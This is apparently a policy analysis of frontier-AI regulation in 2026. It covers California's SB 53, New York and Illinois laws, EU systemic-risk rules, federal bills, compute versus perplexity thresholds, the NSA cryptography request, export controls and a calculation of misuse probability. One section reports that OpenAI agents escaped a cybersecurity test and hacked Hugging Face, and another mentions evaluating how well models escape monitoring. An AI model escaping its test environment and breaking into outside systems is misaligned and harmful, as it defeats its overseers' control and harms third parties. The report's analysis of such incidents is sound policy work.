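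SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes it as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. A company can legally release a model that is excellent at hacking if the company's own framework allows it and its disclosures are true. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is reasonable, but a transparency law leaves the company to decide how much danger is acceptable.

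When Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have largely followed it. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 18 hours, so the fine alone will not deter it. The audits Illinois requires may matter more, because an outside auditor can find a broken promise that the company would not have reported. Illinois is the first state to require such audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

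The EU's rules come closest to regulating capabilities themselves, though a developer does not break the law merely because its model has a dangerous capability. The rules classify a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to meet this test, but its developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level. The developer of a model with systemic risk must reduce the risks as well as describe them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

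### A break-in that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The likely reason is another late change to the bill, which limited some categories of critical incident to those that result in harm. For several of these, the statute requires a death or an injury. Regulators would want to study a break-in that hurts nobody, because it reveals an ability before anyone has used it to cause a disaster.

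The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, said California should have kept his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill defined reportable incidents more broadly. It would also have banned developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is the closest California's legislature has come to passing a capability ban. The ban on release wouldn't have stopped the Hugging Face hack, because the agents were still in testing.

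The hack led several parties to change their positions. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to write new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Anthropic then told him that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, 2026).

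### Federal bills that would let the government block a model

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law as of 4 December 2026.

The FRONTIER Act began as a milder bill, which two Republicans introduced in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its audits, incident reports and uniform national standards, meant to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, later revised it. Her version would leave stronger state laws in place and let the government block a model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's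 MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

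Congress has been slow even with less ambitious bills. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Under SB 53, an official who suspects a problem has to find evidence of it. An approval rule like Schiff's would instead require the developer to satisfy the official before release. The official would then face the difficulty described in the last section, that a test that finds no dangerous capability may only mean the testers did not try hard enough. Approval before release would also come too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face hack. Evaluators inside the company might have anticipated that hack if they had access to the tests.

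Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Such a threshold needs to specify a probability. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a $2 billion disaster, the possible damage is twice the limit but the expected damage is only $2 million. Officials and developers would probably also disagree about the probability, because nobody can measure it directly.

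The investor David Sacks criticized the draft for a different reason. He pointed out that it treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, and warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

### Does compute still measure capability?

For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate the compute of the main training run as

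*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters in use for each token and *D* is the number of tokens of text. A model that uses 200 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than twice the EU's threshold and about a quarter of California's. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, the experiment on filtering biology from training data, needed about 2.3 × 10²², or one part in 4,400 of California's threshold.

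A regulator can work out how many operations a training run will use before it starts, without testing the model or proving that it lacks an ability. But a threshold based on this number is useful only as long as models with dangerous abilities need more operations than the threshold allows. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026).

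California's definition counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a social media clarification that Kaplan's figure includes later training too. Most of the year's Claude models are therefore not "frontier models" in California, even with later training counted.

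Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because a company needs to have trained, or started training, only one model above the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that Kaplan's wording allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it. But the duty to post a report before release applies to each new frontier model, so a very capable model below the threshold would not need one. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a less careful company could release an equally capable model without one.

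The other laws define the models they cover slightly differently. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but also required a training cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by *distillation*, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of an expensive one, if the computation for the cheaper model cost over $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's. If New York and Illinois now rely on California's figure alone, most of the 2026 Claude models fall outside their definitions too. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, so many of the same models are probably above it.

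Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). An outside estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) is that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two, which is below even the EU's threshold. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost less than $500,000 in three years, even if chips got no cheaper.

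A fixed threshold therefore covers more companies each year as they buy more chips, while the models just below it become more dangerous. Lowering the threshold sixfold every year would keep it at the same level of ability but would soon cover thousands of firms, as Sacks fears. California's legislators anticipated part of this problem. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the statute, includes their finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The state's technology department also has to recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

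The disclosure is also a problem for treaties that would rely on monitoring large data centres. One proposal, Plan A, would let laboratories share their algorithms openly, on the assumption that only monitored clusters are big enough to use them. BackslashN argued that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough, or may be already. There are also many computers to monitor outside the large AI laboratories. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories of Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

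### Limiting models by perplexity

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a different yardstick. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's internal scores for *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, its average loss over *n* tokens is

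*L* = −(1/*n*) · Σ ln *pᵢ*,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures it after pretraining and before the later stages, on company code that it keeps out of the training data.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. It reports that OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which its models began solving open mathematical problems. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for evolving limits on how far AI may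 exceed human ability, and wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September. Their essay names no outside body to check compliance.

A limit on a model's loss would account for improvements in algorithms, which a limit on compute misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calling perplexity, which is calculated from loss, a natural metric for setting limits.

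Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but objected that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 but a lower capability score, 137 against 149. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted most of the progress of those years.

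Second, Kaplan objected that laboratories could easily game the measure. For example, a company close to the limit could stop pretraining early and move the rest of the text into a stage with a different name. Third, he argued that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another concern from Anthropic, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. The next model might then improve abruptly once the limit was lifted.

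Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 1.125, and their perplexities are about 2.5 and 3.1. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this. The larger problem is that each company tests on its own private code, which nobody else can inspect. An outside evaluator could keep one secret test for everyone, but would need access to each company's unfinished models.

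Anthropic would test finished models and also measure how well they can escape monitoring and how much of the next model's development they do themselves. It would let independent evaluators see the work inside each laboratory. This approach describes the danger better, but it gives up the single number that made OpenAI's idea attractive. A limit on perplexity also restrains the whole model, including its usefulness in medicine or teaching, to restrain a few of its abilities, much as hiding judges' names restricts everyone to stop a few people from ranking them.

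### Asking laboratories to stop looking

Governments can also try to hold back results instead of models. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks.

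Cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A weakness in a cipher is a mathematical fact, so another team with a good enough model can find it independently. Secrecy protects the public only until another team finds the weakness or engineers replace the cipher.

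Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. If the same lag applied to cryptography and replacing a cipher took three years, secrecy would last for about the first sixth of that time. The secrecy would help only if the companies used those months to tell the people who maintain the vulnerable systems.

Goldwasser's argument works better against a pause in research than against withholding details. A laboratory that stops its research will not learn which ciphers to replace, but it could continue and warn the right engineers without publishing a working attack. The NSA is also an awkward coordinator, because its job includes breaking foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. But the request had some practical advantages over a public ban. It went to two known companies, didn't require a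 definition of forbidden research, and didn't reveal to the rest of the world exactly where to look.

### China's export controls and America's imports

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the ministry adopts a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's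 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The exemption for public technology is sensible because nobody can recall downloaded copies, but it means the controls can affect only future releases. Exempting access through a website lets foreigners use an ability while the company keeps the weights and can still screen requests. The controls are quite well designed as a measure against misuse, but their effect will depend on how freely officials grant the simpler licences. If officials approve nearly every open-source release, the controls will not block the most dangerous way for models to leave the country.

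On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

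A rule for federal contractors would be fairly easy to enforce, because contractors are audited and can lose their contracts. European regulators took a similar approach to Clearview AI, putting pressure on its customers when they could not collect fines from the company. The contractor rule would reduce dependence on China but would do almost nothing to stop a criminal from using a downloaded model to attack a hospital. More capable American open models would give the criminal more options. The chairmen's proposals therefore conflict with a ban on dangerous capabilities, unless the American models leave those capabilities out.

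### How far the comparison with inference bans goes

A law on dangerous capabilities is in some ways easier to enforce than a ban on profiling judges, because only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, while anyone with a laptop can profile a judge. These companies need expensive chips and large data centres, and they have known offices, employees who may report violations, and assets that a court can seize. Like Indian clinics with registered ultrasound machines, they cannot hide. Of the four steps that enforcement requires, attribution and punishment are much easier against OpenAI than against Clearview AI in Europe or the anonymous operator of a nudification site.

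Breaches are harder to notice and prove because much of the evidence is inside the company, which runs most of the tests and knows which ones it left out. The company may use its best models internally for months before anyone outside sees them. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures include an internal model with a better loss than GPT-6.2. A rule that applies only after release doesn't cover this period. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but the state has to rely largely on the information they send.

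The advantage of having only a few developers is also temporary, because falling training costs bring in more of them. Once one developer publishes its weights, anyone with suitable hardware can have the ability without training anything. Dangerous abilities are often useful too. Banning the ranking of judges prevents some research, but removing a model's ability to find software flaws also takes it from the people who fix them. A developer may also produce such an ability without wanting it, as Moonshot did when its model kept getting better at hacking. A fine can discourage a company from making a forbidden ranking, but it doesn't give engineers a way to train a model that programs well but is bad at breaking into computers.

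### When one failure is enough

The largest difference is how many violations each ban can have and still succeed. If 500 people were able to profile French judges and five did, 99% would have obeyed the law, and most legislators would call it a success. If 500 people had a model capable of helping with a biological weapon and five used it for that purpose, the law would have failed completely.

Suppose that each of *n* holders of a capability misuses it with probability *p* in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one misuse is

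1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance that each holder misuses it | 5 holders | 50 holders | 500 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

If each holder of a capability has a 1% chance of misusing it, misuse by at least one becomes more likely than not at 69 holders. For 500 holders to be as safe as five, each would have to be about a hundred times less likely to misuse it. The risk also accumulates over time. If five holders each have a 1% chance of misusing the capability every year, the chance of at least one misuse within ten years is 39.5%.

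It is not quite realistic to assume that holders are independent and equally dangerous. They are not independent if they all rely on the same safeguard. If one flaw would expose all 500 at once and has a 1% chance of appearing, the chance of a failure is only 1%, but all 500 would fail together. Some holders are also much more dangerous than others. Adding 495 university hospitals to five careful companies may hardly change the total risk, whereas adding one terrorist group could change it more than all the hospitals do. An open release matters because the developer gives up any say over who the holders are.

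The calculation also counts attempts at misuse, whether or not they succeed. Someone with a capable model may still lack a laboratory, money or patience, and the police may stop them. If each holder has a 1% chance of trying and nine in ten attempts fail, the second row of the table gives the chance of a successful misuse.

### Delay or better defences

Supporters of limits can defend them as temporary measures. Under the assumptions above, restricting an ability to five holders for three years leaves a 14% chance of at least one misuse, while giving it to 500 makes one practically certain. Under Pachocki's proposal, for example, laboratories would wait at each limit until their monitoring improved. Ziosi and others make a related case for laws like SB 53 in their Carnegie report. They warn that acting too early can entrench bad policy and acting too late can leave society exposed, and they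 want the law to generate better evidence in the meantime.

People who prefer to strengthen defences reply that a limit also delays the defenders, who need the best models to find flaws before attackers do. A limit restrains only the companies that sign up to it, so others can catch up. Kaplan's figures make this reply stronger than it was a year ago, because more groups can catch up, and do so secretly, when less compute is needed. One commenter on backslashN's post concluded that an international pause could not last as long as its designers had assumed.

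A little evidence so far suggests that defences are working. Epoch AI found that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents in September than in June, when Claude Fable 5 launched. But three months is a short time, and Anthropic screened that model's answers on hacking. A survey of adults also provides little evidence about attacks on companies or power stations.

The table shows that the two positions conflict less than their supporters suggest. Five holders with a 1% chance each of successful misuse create the same overall risk, 4.9%, as 500 holders with a 0.01% chance each. The delay is worthwhile if better defences can make successful misuse a hundred times rarer before the number of holders grows a hundredfold. If defences have not improved by the time the weights become public, the delay will only have postponed the danger.

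The benefit of a delay therefore depends on how quickly defences can be put in place. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, and a model that finds the flaw can often write the fix. Developing a new vaccine takes months at best, and then people have to make it, deliver it and agree to take it. Six months' warning could be enough to fix most of the important software that an AI model can break, but it would leave very little time to prepare for a new virus.
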